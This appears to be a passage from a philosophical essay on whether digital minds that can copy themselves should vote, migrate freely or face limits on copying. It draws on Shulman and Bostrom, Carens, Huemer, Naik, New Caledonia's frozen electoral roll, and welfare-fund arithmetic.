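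Shulman and Bostrom defend vote sharing by asking what humans would accept for themselves. If people could duplicate themselves at will, they would probably change their constitutions to stop the rich from multiplying before elections. A rule that humans would accept for human copies may also be acceptable for digital ones. Vote sharing's greatest strength seems to be that it applies to anyone who copies themselves, without ranking digital minds below humans.

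In *Ideas wanted*, an online discussion of democracy among emulated people, one participant suggested that everyone who now has a vote should keep it, and that anyone who makes a copy should divide their voting power with it. Total voting power would never change, and as long as copies started with their original's opinions, the balance between parties would shift only when somebody changed their mind.

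How the vote is divided matters. If each new copy takes half of its maker's share, an original that makes one copy a year gives the first copy half a vote, the second a quarter and the third an eighth. After ten years, the original has less than a thousandth of a vote. Dividing the vote equally among the whole lineage avoids this, but lets one member dilute the shares of all the others. If one of the thousand minds makes a million more copies of itself, it and its new copies will hold 99.9% of the lineage's vote, and the share of each of the other 999 minds will fall from a thousandth to about a millionth.

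A hacker could use the same trick against an enemy by stealing their stored state and running a million copies, which would nearly wipe out the victim's vote. A contributor to the discussion proposed a punishment that might help, in which anyone who makes an illegal copy loses their own rights and property to it. Another asked what would happen to somebody who made 100 copies before the police arrived, since a hundredth of one person's property may be too little to live on. That is a good reason to keep the vote separate from everything else, since a mind with only a hundredth of a vote still needs its full supply of electricity to survive.

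Making copies share a vote is most plausible on the first day, when they are nearly identical. Suppose a thousand copies share one vote, and one of them moves to another town, changes its religion, marries and loses touch with the others. Forty years later, it still has only a thousandth of a vote because of something its original did before it existed. Human identical twins each get a full vote, however alike they are.

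We could let each copy's share grow with age. With n minds in the lineage, a copy might start with 1/n of a vote and gain the rest steadily over thirty years, so that after t years it has 1/n + (1 − 1/n) × t/30. This treats the forty-year-old copy fairly, but the lineage's total number of votes is no longer fixed. Three million copies made today would have about 100,000 votes between them after one year, and would decide our imaginary election after thirty. Human parents also create future voters, but they have far fewer children.

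Several contributors to the discussion explained why a more appealing rule, giving votes only to copies that have really diverged, might fail. One thought that a required percentage of difference would be too easy to fake. Another pointed out that makers could design minds that never diverged, and that selection would favour such minds if voting in blocs were advantageous. A third objected that if the government specifies how copies must differ so that they will vote differently, it might as well skip the vote and choose the policy itself. The secret ballot also prevents officials from checking whether copies still vote alike. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar, discussing tests of sentience, argue that it insults a fellow citizen to examine their mind before granting them political standing. A test of whether a copy had diverged enough from its siblings seems open to the same objection.

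The rule also doesn't cover near-copies built from scratch. An owner could train a new mind on another mind's answers until the two agreed about everything, without copying the stored state. The new mind would be the first of its lineage by descent, so it might claim a whole vote. Training is slower than copying and costs far more, but a company that needed only 43,000 votes in the right states might find it worthwhile. Bostrom and Shulman's warning covers this case, because it concerns the mass production of reliable supporters by any method.

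A mind built from scratch may not have a vote to share. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that a creator share its voting power with the mind it creates, but a company has no vote. If each new lineage gets one vote instead, the result depends on what counts as a new lineage. Emma, who descends from thousands of volunteers, might be entitled to a fraction of each volunteer's vote, one of her own, or nothing. And if two lineages merge into one mind that keeps both votes, a rich mind could accumulate votes by absorbing poor ones.

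### Fractions, delays and separate chambers

Other rules handle some of these cases better. To compare them, suppose a country has 150 million human voters and 1.5 billion digital minds, which belong to ten lineages and double in number every year. Everyone votes, and no copies die.

| Rule | Votes held by digital minds | Share of all votes |
|---|---|---|
| One vote per mind | 1.5 billion | 91% |
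| 15% of a vote per mind | 225 million | 60% |
| A full vote after five years | 47 million | 24% |
| Vote sharing within each lineage | 10 | almost none |

Open-borders advocates have considered giving human newcomers a fraction of a vote. *Open borders and the viability of democracy*, a post on the Open Borders site, suggests that if 200 million immigrants came to the United States, they could have fewer votes than natives, which would give them a political voice while natives remained in control. The post notes that Americans already put up with a Senate in which voters in small states have ten or more times the representation of voters in large ones.

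Schwitzgebel considers fractional votes for a different reason. If we thought an AI system was 15% likely to be a person, we might give it 15% of a vote. He finds this unsatisfactory, because if the system is a person it becomes a second-class citizen, and if it isn't, 15% of a vote could still do great damage when there are many such systems. If the systems can be copied without limit, any fixed fraction also only delays a digital majority. A weight of 15% delays it by fewer than three doublings of the digital population, and a weight of 1% by fewer than seven.

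A waiting period has the same weakness. If copies double every year, only one in 32 is at least five years old, but the number who are that old doubles every year too. In the country in the table, digital minds would have a majority of votes within two years. A contributor to *Ideas wanted* compared such a delay to the eighteen years that human children wait, and another pointed out a modest benefit, that it would stop people from multiplying right before an election and merging again afterwards.

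The law would also have to specify whether the waiting period is measured in calendar years or in years as the mind experiences them. A mind that runs a thousand times faster than a human lives through five years in less than two days. If the law counted calendar years, an owner might switch copies off and store them until they were old enough to vote, or overwrite an eligible copy with a newer mind and keep the registration. A company that wanted no voters among its workers could delete each copy shortly before its fifth birthday and start a new one. Any waiting period would therefore need strong protection against deletion, because otherwise it would give owners a reason to kill copies before they could vote.

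Giving humans and digital minds separate chambers of parliament would protect humans however many copies there were. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar ask whether humans and artificial persons would share one constitutional order or live as two groups, under something like the rules Rawls proposed for relations between peoples. A parliament with two such chambers would fall between these arrangements. If every law needed a majority in both, eight billion copies could not abolish human property rights, nor could humans vote to delete the copies. Belgium already requires majorities among both its Dutch-speaking and its French-speaking members of parliament for certain laws.

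This may be the sturdiest of the arrangements, but it has drawbacks. If each chamber can block the other, existing law stays in force when they disagree, and humans will have written most of it. The digital chamber would also need its own way of counting voters, since one lineage could otherwise multiply until it controlled every seat. An emulation of a human citizen might belong in either chamber. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar wonder whether a human could choose to live under the constitution for artificial persons, or an artificial person under the one for humans. Separate chambers also have an ugly history. In 1984 South Africa's white government gave chambers to the citizens it classed as Coloured and Indian, kept effective control for the white chamber, and gave the Black majority no chamber at all.

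Voting rules can't control everything that influences an election. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* makes a case for letting digital people own property, sign contracts and sue humans who harm them, but warns that some rights could make a takeover easier by giving digital people more legitimate power. A lineage of copies with a single vote could still own newspapers and employ a million tireless campaigners. Bostrom and Shulman think freedom of speech may need to be adapted for minds with superhuman abilities, much as campaign finance laws restrict billionaires.

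All these rules also depend on digital minds being willing to obey them. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar recall that Rawls thought people accept fair terms partly because they are roughly equal in power, so that none can dominate the rest. Minds that can multiply and live on electricity may need human cooperation less, and a human veto would do little if they could ignore it.

### Does living somewhere earn a vote?

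Open-borders advocates disagree about whether newcomers should be able to vote. Caplan and Naik see no solid reason to expect immigrant voters to cause a disaster, but they say anyone who fears one should let immigrants in and deny them the vote. A government could lengthen the current wait for citizenship, make it permanent, or let immigrants vote once they have paid $100,000 in taxes. They think any of these would be far better for immigrants than exclusion.

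Denying digital minds the vote would stop copies from swinging elections. The tax threshold would at least make swinging them expensive, since the three million copies in our example would have to pay $300 billion first. But these offers seem fair to migrants partly because migrants can refuse them. A Nigerian nurse can compare life in Texas without a vote to life in Lagos with one, whereas a copy has no earlier life to return to. It might remember agreeing to the terms, if its original accepted them before the copying, but one mind's agreement probably can't bind a thousand others for life.

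One might reply that the copy would never have existed without these terms. Bradley and Saad consider a similar defence of the company that made Emma, and doubt that benefiting someone cancels a wrong done to them. They quote Schwitzgebel's comparison with a man who supports a colleague's pay rise and then punches her in the nose.

Carens would object to permanent exclusion even for humans who had agreed to it. In his 2013 book *The Ethics of Immigration*, he argues that people become members of a society by living in it, as they work, make friends, raise children and obey its laws. The longer they stay, the stronger their claim to citizenship becomes, whatever terms they accepted when they arrived. He allows a state to treat tourists and temporary workers differently from citizens, but thinks the difference has to end after enough years.

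Some digital minds would fit this argument well. Shulman and Bostrom note that we may have closer social ties to digital assistants and administrators who work among us than to human strangers in distant countries. Sebo suggests that AI systems that live in a political community and have a stake in it might have some claim to take part in its politics. His interviewer, Luisa Rodriguez, asks whether an AI system made in the United States would be an American citizen, and what would happen if someone copied it and sent the copy to China.

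Copying also makes it hard to say how long a mind has lived somewhere. Suppose the digital mind that has lived in Ohio for twenty years is copied a thousand times. Each copy remembers the twenty years, the neighbours and the local elections. If remembered residence counts, all thousand copies qualify for citizenship on their first day. If it doesn't, each has to build up residence from zero, despite its memories of the town. The second answer is probably closer to Carens's reasons, because the ties he has in mind are mutual, and a friend whom all the copies remember may have known only the original.

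A copy that has lived its own life in Ohio for twenty years will have the same kind of claim as a human immigrant who has lived there as long. Carens did not write about digital minds, but his view seems to rule out permanently giving such a copy a thousandth of a vote. His view also makes a waiting period seem the fairest of the rules, although it does the least to stop a maker willing to wait for its copies to get the vote.

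### New Caledonia's frozen roll

The conflict between protecting a host population and recognising long residence has already arisen in New Caledonia, a group of South Pacific islands that France took in 1853. The indigenous Kanak people are now about 41% of the population, partly because France encouraged others to settle. In 1972 the prime minister, Pierre Messmer, recommended large-scale immigration of French citizens to head off Kanak nationalism. Someone who could copy digital minds could change an electorate in roughly the same way.

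After years of violence in New Caledonia, the French state and the territory's leaders agreed in the 1998 Nouméa Accord to restrict who could vote for its provincial assemblies and congress. Broadly, the vote went to people who lived there by 1998 and met a ten-year residence rule, and to their children. France wrote this frozen electoral roll into its constitution in 2007. French citizens who arrived later can vote for the president of France, but not for the bodies that run most of the territory's affairs. In 2005 the European Court of Human Rights accepted a ten-year residence requirement because of New Caledonia's history and its unfinished move towards self-government.

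The frozen roll kept recent settlers from outvoting the Kanak, but it excluded more people every year. It barred about 8% of the territory's voters from provincial elections in 1999 and 19% by 2023. Some of those excluded had lived there for more than twenty years, and others had been born there. In May 2024 France's National Assembly approved a bill to admit anyone with ten years' residence, which would have added roughly 25,000 voters. Riots broke out, fourteen people died, and the government dropped the bill. An agreement signed at Bougival in July 2025 would have opened the roll gradually, but the main independence coalition rejected it the next month. At the end of 2025 the frozen roll was still in force, and parliament had postponed the provincial elections to June 2026 at the latest.

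This is some evidence that a democracy can limit votes to protect a host population, and can persuade a human rights court that it has good reasons. But those reasons would not apply as easily to humans and digital minds. The Kanak had lost most of their land to a colonial power, and the newcomers the roll excluded were citizens of that power. Humans, by contrast, would be protecting themselves from beings they had made and often owned.

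The excluded share of voters would also grow much faster with copies. In New Caledonia it took 24 years to rise from 8% to 19%, and even at that pace the exclusion became hard to defend. If the excluded voters were copies that doubled every year, their share would rise from 8% to more than half in four years.

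## Does a right to free movement hold however many come?

France limited the votes of newcomers to New Caledonia but left French citizens free to move there. Many advocates of open borders would approve of putting free movement ahead of voting rights. They think that people have a right to move, and that a right does not lapse because many people want to use it. If they are right, the enormous number of digital minds that could arrive may matter less, though none of these advocates was writing about digital minds.

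### Arguments without a forecast

In *A case for open borders that is radically agnostic about migrant count*, Naik sketched five arguments meant to work whether few or many people moved. He still thought the number mattered, and had just written another post on why advocates should try to estimate it.

Two of Naik's arguments don't depend on how many people would come. The simpler is that people have a right to migrate, so a state wrongs each person it turns away, however many others apply. The other is that open borders would be worthwhile even on the lowest estimate of how many would move. He thinks either 10 million people over a decade or 200 million over two or three years would make a huge difference.

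The argument from the lowest estimate is a good answer to someone who doubts that open borders would achieve much. It doesn't help against the fear of swamping, because even if a small flow would do good, a very large one could do harm. Economists also disagree about how much good to expect. Freiman and Hidalgo, in *Only Libertarianism Can Provide a Robust Justification for Open Borders*, cite a model in which free migration raises world output by about 12%, or perhaps only 7%, in the medium term, far less than the doubling that Caplan and Naik expect.

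Naik's other three arguments reintroduce a limit on numbers. One treats open borders as a distant goal that governments would approach in small steps, whose effects we understand better. Raising a yearly quota for migrants is a step that stays small. Permission to copy is a small step only if it also caps the total number of copies, because a thousand copies can become a billion in twenty doublings. Another relies on rising rents and falling wages to slow migration, but these would slow copying less.

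His remaining argument is that migration will continue until a worker gains only about 50% by moving. We can't say how many people will move before then, but we know roughly how it ends, with wages in poor countries much closer to those in rich ones. Governments that are losing workers may reform, and emigrants may come home to build factories. Copying has no such effect on a home country, because nobody leaves it. If copies made wages converge, it would be towards the cost of running a machine, which few humans would welcome however many copies it took.

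That leaves the right to migrate. Whether it can answer the fear of swamping depends on what its defenders think could outweigh it.

### A right that disaster can outweigh

Huemer argues that people have a right against harmful coercion, and that a government that turns migrants back with armed guards coerces them and usually harms them. He concludes that there is a right to immigrate, but only a prima facie one, meaning that special circumstances can cancel or outweigh it. Someone who agreed to the coercion beforehand, for example, may have no complaint. Preventing a great enough evil can also outweigh the right, since Huemer thinks it may be justified to kill one innocent person if that is necessary to save a million.

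In a later chapter, *The Right to Move versus the Right to Exclude*, Huemer argues that violating a right is justified only if it does much more good than harm. Preventing ordinary economic costs doesn't meet this standard. A man who physically stops a rival from reaching a job interview can't excuse himself by saying that the rival would have worked for less. And if immigrants cost the state more than they pay in, it could tax them more or give them fewer benefits, either of which would harm them less than keeping them out.

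Huemer doesn't think cultural change qualifies either. Suppose your neighbours are converting to Buddhism or selling their houses to Buddhists, and you would rather live among Christians. You may not smash their statues, drive them out or block the road to new ones, even if you are right that the neighbourhood will soon be Buddhist. He would presumably say the same about copies with unfamiliar customs, as long as they left their neighbours free to live as before.

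Critics reply that this understates the interest in culture. People may need a familiar culture to feel at home, which is more than a preference for neighbours like themselves, and many of us accept the practice in Canada and Australia of setting land aside for indigenous peoples. Most migrants to the United States are not starving, so the comparison with a hungry man on his way to market may exaggerate what they stand to lose.

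A post on Econlib argues that nobody has a right to a culture, because a culture is made of other people's choices about what to eat, whom to marry and how to worship, and guaranteeing it would mean controlling those people. This is persuasive when people make those choices for themselves, but less so if a company has chosen the tastes of a million copies before running them. Even the philosopher Michael Dummett, who campaigned for immigrants, thought that a people has a right not to be submerged by another culture. He added that this right very rarely applies, but mass copying could make it apply often.

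Barry fears that a billion people would come and American society would collapse. Huemer does think this fear weighty enough to justify restricting immigration, but he doubts the forecast. Americans are free to live anywhere in their country, yet 57% have never lived outside their present state and 37% have never lived outside the city where they were born. In 2009 about 9.1 million people entered the lottery for American green cards, or 0.3% of the population of the eligible countries. Adding the four million already waiting for visas gives about 13 million people who had taken any step towards moving legally.

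Since nobody can be sure, he suggests opening the border in stages. The United States could admit a million more people each year than the year before, until everyone who wanted to come had done so or serious harm appeared. If harm appeared, the country could freeze or lower the number.

Huemer's reasoning could therefore justify a limit on copies, even for someone who agrees with everything he wrote about migrants. He thinks a collapse is unlikely mainly because most people prefer to stay where they are, but that preference gives us no reason to expect few copies. If copies multiplied until humans could neither live on their wages nor protect themselves by voting, humans would be at least as badly off as Barry feared.

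His plan to open the border in stages would also be much riskier with digital minds. Legal immigration was close to a million a year when he wrote, and after ten years of his plan about 65 million people would have come. If serious harm appeared then and Congress took a year to respond, another 12 million would arrive. If copies were doubling every month, a year's delay would multiply their number by about 4,000.

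### Does harm grow in step with numbers?

Huemer argues that larger numbers should make no difference, at least to the fear of bad voting. He imagines a misguided neighbour who would stay away from the polls only if beaten on election day. Hiring thugs to do it would be wrong, because the beating is a certain harm and one vote has only about one chance in ten million of deciding a presidential election. Being shut out of a safe country for life may well be worse than a beating every four years, so the threat of one bad vote can't justify exclusion either. Excluding a million people does a million times as much harm as excluding one, and he thinks their votes can't do more than a million times the harm of one vote, so exclusion is still out of proportion.

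He reasons that each further vote must add less to the probability than the one before, because a probability can't rise above 1. But a probability can rise faster and faster over many votes before it levels off. Suppose that Party A expects to win by 3 million votes, and the real margin follows a bell curve around that figure with a standard deviation of 1 million. One extra vote for Party B then has about one chance in 226 million of changing the result. Three million extra votes have about an even chance of changing it, which is nearly forty times the chance per vote.

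Other harms also have thresholds. For example, a fixed fund might pay everyone, including copies, an equal basic income that starts at twice what a human needs to live on. While there are fewer copies than humans, each new copy lowers the payment and makes the humans somewhat less comfortable. Once there are more copies than humans, the payment no longer covers a human's food and rent, and anyone who depends on it is in danger.

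Let n be the number of newcomers, b the harm that exclusion does to each, and H(n) the harm that admitting them would do to the host population. Exclusion is justified only if H(n) is greater than k × b × n, where k is well above 1 because the harm that exclusion prevents must be much greater than the harm it does. Because H(n) can grow faster than n, a society that ought to admit a thousand newcomers might be entitled to refuse a billion. If H(n) grew only in proportion to n, the number of newcomers would not affect whether exclusion is justified.

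But the harm a host population can suffer is limited, while the number of copies could keep rising. Suppose a disaster would harm each of 8.3 billion humans fifty times as much as exclusion harms one copy, and that k is 10. Exclusion is then justified only until the number of excluded copies reaches 41.5 billion. If copies equalled humans in number and then doubled every year, they would pass that number in a little over two years.

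Huemer doesn't consider such numbers, and many people who believe in rights would refuse to settle the matter by adding up harms. Adding them up also assumes that exclusion harms each copy, which may be false of a copy that nobody has made. So it matters greatly whether the excluded copies are existing minds at the border or minds that somebody would like to create.

### Liberty and public order

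Carens bases his limit on a different argument, adapted from Rawls. Rawls asked what rules people would choose for their society if they did not know their own class, race, talents or beliefs. Carens thinks they should not know their country either. Any of them might be in love with a foreigner, or belong to a religion with few followers at home, so they would insist on a right to migrate. But every liberty depends on public order. If unlimited immigration would bring chaos, they would accept a limit, even though each of them might be the one kept out.

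Carens attaches strict conditions to limiting immigration for the sake of public order. There must be a reasonable expectation of disorder, not just a possibility, based on "evidence and ways of reasoning acceptable to all". The disorder must be an unintended result of many people each acting justly, so riots by citizens who hate immigrants don't count. And a state may restrict immigration only as far as order requires, even if voters want a stricter limit. Carens sets out these conditions for an ideal world in which people try to act justly, but he asks readers to remember them in the real one.

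He thinks some restriction would probably be justified if the number of people seeking to enter a rich country really were overwhelming, but it would still have to be much looser than the policy of the time. People who had been denied basic liberties would normally have priority over those who only wanted better jobs.

Mass copying fits the condition about just actions well. A hospital might order more copies of a good nurse, a digital mind might want a descendant, and a charity might pay to create happy lives. None of them would mean harm, but together they could exhaust the electricity supply or the fund for basic incomes. But if humans attacked data centres because they disliked living alongside digital minds, the disorder would be the humans' fault and would not count against the copies.

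The condition about evidence is harder to meet. Officials could probably count running copies more accurately than pollsters can predict migration, so they might have good evidence that numbers were about to rise sharply. They would have much weaker evidence that chaos would follow. If some digital minds were already members of society, the evidence would also have to be acceptable to them. Nobody has yet established that any digital mind exists, so a government could hardly claim now that the condition had been met.

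Copies might also take over without disorder. Suppose a digital majority lawfully raised taxes on land until most humans had to sell theirs. Carens holds that economic losses to current citizens don't justify restricting immigration, because liberty comes first. The land tax would leave free speech and the vote intact, but his limit would apply if the majority abolished those liberties or if hunger led to a breakdown of order.

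He allows one exception that might help humans. In a world that is not yet just, a state may sometimes restrict a liberty for economic reasons if this makes the worst-off better off and brings full liberty for everyone closer. When the migrants are human, the worst-off are usually the people trying to get in. If copies were cheap to keep alive and drove wages below what a human can live on, the worst-off might be the humans already there.

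Carens thought his case for open borders was stronger because three rival theories all supported it. For copies, the theories would probably disagree. In Nozick's theory, the state may only protect individual rights, so it could hardly stop someone from running copies on her own machines unless the copies violated other people's rights. A utilitarian, who wants the greatest total welfare, would accept any number of copies that increased the total, even if humans were worse off. Rawls's theory would permit a limit to protect liberty and order. We would therefore have to choose between the theories before we could say how many copies to allow, a choice Carens did not have to make for migrants.

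He later argued for open borders without relying on any of the three. As Hoesch and Mooren (2020) explain in *Joseph Carens*, his book *The Ethics of Immigration* starts from Article 13 of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which says that people may move freely within their own country. He argues that whatever justifies that freedom also justifies freedom to move between countries. Philosophers call this the cantilever argument because it extends from a right that most people already accept. The book presents open borders as a principle for judging present arrangements, not as a policy for the near future.

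Hoesch and Mooren also describe Carens's earlier work on Fiji, where British rulers had brought in labourers from India. Carens defended some rather illiberal restrictions on land sales, provided they were likely to benefit indigenous Fijians. The labourers, like copies ordered as staff, came because someone more powerful wanted them. The restrictions protected something the host population needed without requiring anyone to leave, and humans might likewise be able to stop copies from buying up land or food supplies.

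### Slowing down and past alarms

An advocate could accept all this and still object that disaster would justify only admitting newcomers more slowly. Huemer would freeze or lower immigration once harm appeared, and Carens allows no more restriction than is needed to keep order. Freiman and Hidalgo think any plausible theory must let a state suspend normal rights to prevent a disaster, and they consider whether a state could refuse a billion foreigners to avoid its own destruction. But they require strong evidence that the disaster would happen and that only restriction could prevent it. They prefer what advocates call keyhole solutions, which address one problem and leave the border open, such as a special tax on immigrants who strain the public finances.

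Limits on the pace of human immigration can be temporary, because a finite number of people want to move. If 900 million people want to move and rich countries admit 10 million a year, the last of them arrives after ninety years. Those who get in have lost only time, but many others would die waiting, which is a serious harm. Huemer can hope for a day when everyone who wishes to come has come, but that day never arrives for digital minds that can be copied without limit.

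Slowing the growth could still achieve a lot. If the law stretched each doubling from one year to ten, a million digital minds would take 130 years to outnumber humans instead of 13. That is long enough for several generations to learn to live with them. But a government that wanted humans to remain a majority for good would have to stop the growth eventually, so a temporary restriction would become permanent.

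In another post, *Keyhole solutions*, Naik says that a remedy should be stable as well as morally permissible. His example is denying immigrants the vote, which might not last because politicians would be tempted to win immigrants' loyalty by offering them citizenship. A limit on copying would face the same temptation, and companies that wanted more copies would add to the pressure.

Caplan and Naik object to the precautionary principle itself, which in the form they discuss requires proof that a radical change is safe before we make it. They point out that nobody in 1860 could predict how freeing millions of slaves would affect American politics, crime and the economy. Nor was it clear in 1960 what would happen if segregation ended for nineteen million black Americans. When South Africa dismantled apartheid in the early 1990s, three nearby countries had, as they put it, virtually collapsed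 after white rule ended. Yet most observers thought a slow phase-out would have been cowardly. They conclude that caution is reasonable when we lose little by waiting, but not when waiting keeps billions of people poor.

Carens adds that nineteenth-century Americans made similar predictions about Catholic and Jewish immigrants from Europe, and about all Asians and Africans. Those predictions turned out to be wrong, so he thinks we should distrust such arguments when people make them again in another form.

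These examples apply fully to digital minds that already exist. If a company owned ten thousand of them and made them work against their will, we should not keep them in that condition until economists had modelled the effects of freeing them. The examples do not apply in the same way to copies that have not been made, because delay does not make those copies suffer as it made slaves suffer. Emancipation also freed a limited number of people, about four million in the United States, and that number could not double within a month.

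Delay could still harm people. If digital minds would cure diseases or make poor countries rich, some people would die because of a limit on them, and Caplan and Naik could fairly say that the cautious were ignoring this. They make a similar point about migration, where the expected gains are so large that even a fifth of the usual estimate would be worth tens of trillions of dollars. But the gains from digital minds would come from their work. A limited number of minds, or machines with no interests, might produce most of those gains, whereas a migrant escapes poverty only by being allowed to move.

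Past false alarms about swamping are good evidence about human immigrants because each wave has had so much in common with the last. We have no earlier waves of copied digital minds to learn from. Predictions that copies will bring disaster may still be false, but the failure of the old predictions is little evidence that they are.

### Moving and multiplying

A digital mind could move from Manila to London much as a person does. An operator in London would start it from its stored state, and the machine in Manila would stop running it. If the machine in Manila kept running it, there would be two minds instead of one. The technical steps are almost the same in both cases, but only the first resembles migration.

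A right to move rests on an individual's reasons for going somewhere. The hungry man in Huemer's story needs to reach the market, and once he has bought his bread, he gains nothing if 999 duplicates of him arrive too. Someone who has fallen in love abroad needs to make the journey only once. A right to move would protect a digital mind that needed to escape a cruel owner or join its friends on another network, but it could do either without leaving a second instance behind.

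The cantilever argument also covers movement but not copying. Article 13 protects movement within a country, so Carens can extend that right to movement between countries, and we could extend it again to a digital mind that wanted to run on a machine in another country. But no state has ever recognised a right to duplicate oneself at home, because nobody could do it, so there is no accepted right to extend to sending duplicates abroad.

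The right at stake might belong to someone other than the copies. If a government forbids a hospital to order a thousand copies of a digital nurse, the hospital could complain as an employer. Freiman and Hidalgo stress that border controls also do wrong to citizens, such as a business owner who wants to hire a willing foreigner. Carens makes the same point about an American farmer and workers from Mexico. Nozick held that a state may not forbid "capitalist acts between consenting adults", and in both of these cases the workers already exist and have agreed to come. The hospital can make an agreement with the original nurse, but the thousand copies who would do the work do not yet exist, so they can neither accept nor refuse.

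The hospital could also complain as the owner of the machines. Its complaint is stronger, because the government really would be using force to stop it from using its own property as it liked. But its loss is mainly money, and Freiman and Hidalgo grant that a property owner's freedom to admit migrants may be limited if it puts other people at a high enough risk. Huemer thinks a right to associate with others carries more weight the more intimate the association, so choosing a spouse matters more than choosing a friend. By that standard, a digital mind that wanted one companion would have a better claim than a company that wanted a million staff.

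The original nurse might have the strongest complaint if she thought of her copies as her descendants. Freiman and Hidalgo point out that citizens already add members to a society by having children, and they deny that a state may control this to shape its membership. If copying is a kind of reproduction, there may be a right to do it. But that would be a right to have descendants, and its defenders would have to explain, without relying on a right to move, how far it extends when one parent can have a million adult children in an afternoon.

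Once the copies exist, however, each has its own right to move. If one country allowed unlimited copying, ten billion digital minds might ask to enter its neighbours, some of them as desperate as the man on his way to the market. Since these minds would already exist, the neighbours could justify keeping them out only by showing that admitting them would be a disaster grave enough to outweigh the rights of ten billion individuals, who might have nowhere else to go.

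## Would it be just to limit copying instead of entry?

A country would have to accept or refuse ten billion digital minds only if somebody had already made them. Before that happened, a society could limit how fast anyone makes more digital minds, while welcoming every existing one as a member who is free to move, work and own property. Advocates of open borders might find this easier to accept than a closed border, since a copy that is never made can't be shut out of the market and left hungry.

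### A baby every few minutes

Shulman and Bostrom test the fairness of a limit on copying by imagining humans who could multiply as fast as digital minds. Suppose people could pour garden waste into a biochemical reactor and get a baby every few minutes. At least a few would have enormous numbers of children they couldn't support, and any welfare system would soon be bankrupt. Societies would probably restrict how fast people could reproduce. Shulman and Bostrom argue that if we would accept that restriction for ourselves, a similar one may be acceptable for digital minds.

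They combine this test with two principles of equality. A mind should not have lower moral status merely because it runs on silicon instead of neurons, or because it began as a copy instead of a baby. A limit on very fast reproduction is consistent with both principles because it would apply equally to a digital mind and a human with a reactor.

But a society can treat everybody alike and still treat them badly. Shulman and Bostrom predict what humans would accept, but humans have accepted some terrible limits on reproduction. The rule would also hardly affect real humans, because they have no such reactor. So the test helps answer the charge of discrimination, but we still have to ask whether a limit is necessary and how heavily it would burden the minds under it.

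### A fixed fund and a growing population

Shulman and Bostrom think a limit is necessary mainly for financial reasons. Many people have proposed a tax-funded universal basic income for workers who lose their jobs to AI. Suppose a country starts with 100 million humans and a million digital minds, and the number of digital minds doubles every year. The country has $2 trillion a year for basic income and divides it equally among all its members, human and digital. A human needs $12,000 a year to live, and a digital mind needs $1,000.

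| Years from the start | Digital minds | Yearly payment to each member |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 million | $19,800 |
| 3 | 8 million | $18,500 |
| 6 | 64 million | $12,200 |
| 7 | 128 million | $8,800 |
| 9 | 512 million | $3,300 |
| 11 | 2 billion | $930 |

The payment hardly changes for the first three years. After seven years it is too small to keep a human alive, and after eleven it is too small to keep a digital mind running. If the fund grew by 10% a year, far faster than most economies do, the payment would be enough to keep a human alive for only two more years.

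These invented figures leave out any taxes the copies pay. A copy that paid in more than it took out would help the fund, no matter how many other copies there were. But if competition pushed its wage down towards its running cost of $1,000, it could not pay for a $12,000 stipend, and the government would have to tax the owners of land and chips instead.

The country could give up equal payments and spend each dollar where it sustained the most life, but humans would then do even worse. In this example, $12,000 keeps either one human or twelve digital minds alive for a year. Shulman and Bostrom imagine a wider gap, in which the money that gives a human one more day gives a digital mind a whole year.

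They conclude that a society could avoid this only by favouring humans over minds with equal status and greater need, by restricting reproduction, or by some of both. Bostrom and Shulman add that any universal safety net would need limits on reproduction in the very long run, but with digital minds it would need them soon.

### Bonds and permits

Shulman and Bostrom suggest two ways to restrict reproduction. One is to make prospective parents post a bond large enough to meet their offspring's needs. They give no figures, but if safe investments earn 4% above inflation, $25,000 would cover a running cost of $1,000 a year indefinitely. A hospital that wanted a thousand copies of a digital nurse would first have to put $25 million in trust for them. The copies would still have that money if the hospital went bankrupt or no longer needed nurses.

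A bond could protect the basic income fund, as long as the copies lived on their bonds rather than the fund. Such a bond resembles the keyhole solutions that advocates of open borders prefer, but it doesn't limit the number of copies. Anyone with $1 trillion could pay for 40 million copies, while a poor digital mind might never be able to afford one.

The other way is to issue reproductive permits under a quota, which can limit the total. In the country above, the fund can pay $12,000 a year to about 166 million members. To keep the payment at that level, a government would stop issuing permits at about 66 million digital minds.

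The government would also have to decide who got the permits. Companies would probably win an auction, and if every mind got an equal share, the largest lineage would get the most. In 1964 the economist Kenneth Boulding proposed giving each woman a licence to have about two children and letting her sell it. No country adopted his plan, which may suggest that people dislike such schemes when the limits apply to them.

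A quota on how many minds may run at once could let an owner delete an old mind and use its permit for a newer one. Shulman and Bostrom worry that current software practices could lead to vast numbers of short lives, and they suggest that dying young may be a great loss, or very unfair, for a mind that could have lived much longer. If owners could not reuse a deleted mind's permit, the quota would at least give them no reason to delete one.

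### Reproductive liberty and its history

Governments have a terrible record of abuse when controlling reproduction. In 1927 the US Supreme Court upheld a Virginia law that let the state sterilise people it considered feeble-minded, and American states sterilised more than 60,000 people during the twentieth century. India sterilised about eight million people in 1976 and 1977, many of them under pressure from officials. Chinese officials enforced the one-child policy partly through forced abortions and sterilisations. Like supporters of limits on copying, the governments of India and China said they were preventing a disaster caused by population growth.

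Much of the horror of these programmes was what officials did to people's bodies. A limit on copying would need no surgery, because officials would only refuse permission to run a file. But the programmes also harmed poor, disabled and despised people most, and copying permits could be unfair in the same way. A government could give them only to minds that never complained. A lottery among the minds that wanted descendants would be safer.

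Bostrom and Shulman think freedom of reproduction needs adapting for beings with superhuman abilities. This is plausible, because having a few children gives human parents most of what they value about parenthood. A rule that let a digital mind have two descendants but not two million would leave it with most of what we mean by the freedom to have a family.

But even two descendants each may be too many if digital minds don't age. A human couple can have two children without enlarging the population in the long run, because the parents eventually die. If no digital minds died and each had one descendant every thirty years, their number would double in that time, and a million of them would outnumber humanity in about 390 years. To hold their number constant, a government would have to forbid nearly all of them to have any descendants.

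The reactor test doesn't clearly support such a strict rule. To apply it fairly, we would have to imagine that humans also never aged, and ask whether they would agree to have almost no more children. They might agree if the alternative was starvation, but this is much less obvious than the claim that they would ration a machine that produced babies every few minutes.

### Copying for profit

A company that orders copies as staff can't appeal to the freedom to have a family. It also lacks the parental instincts and sympathies that protect most human children. Bostrom and Shulman note that firms and states may create digital minds without having these feelings, and they want regulation to prevent the creation of minds that would not have good enough lives. A mind could have a bad life because of its owner's mistreatment or because of its design.

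*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* compares the danger to factory farming. Farmers have bred chickens that grow about four times as fast as those of the 1950s, and the industry slaughters more than 70 billion chickens a year. Owners of digital minds would have a similar reason to design them for output, regardless of the effect on their welfare.

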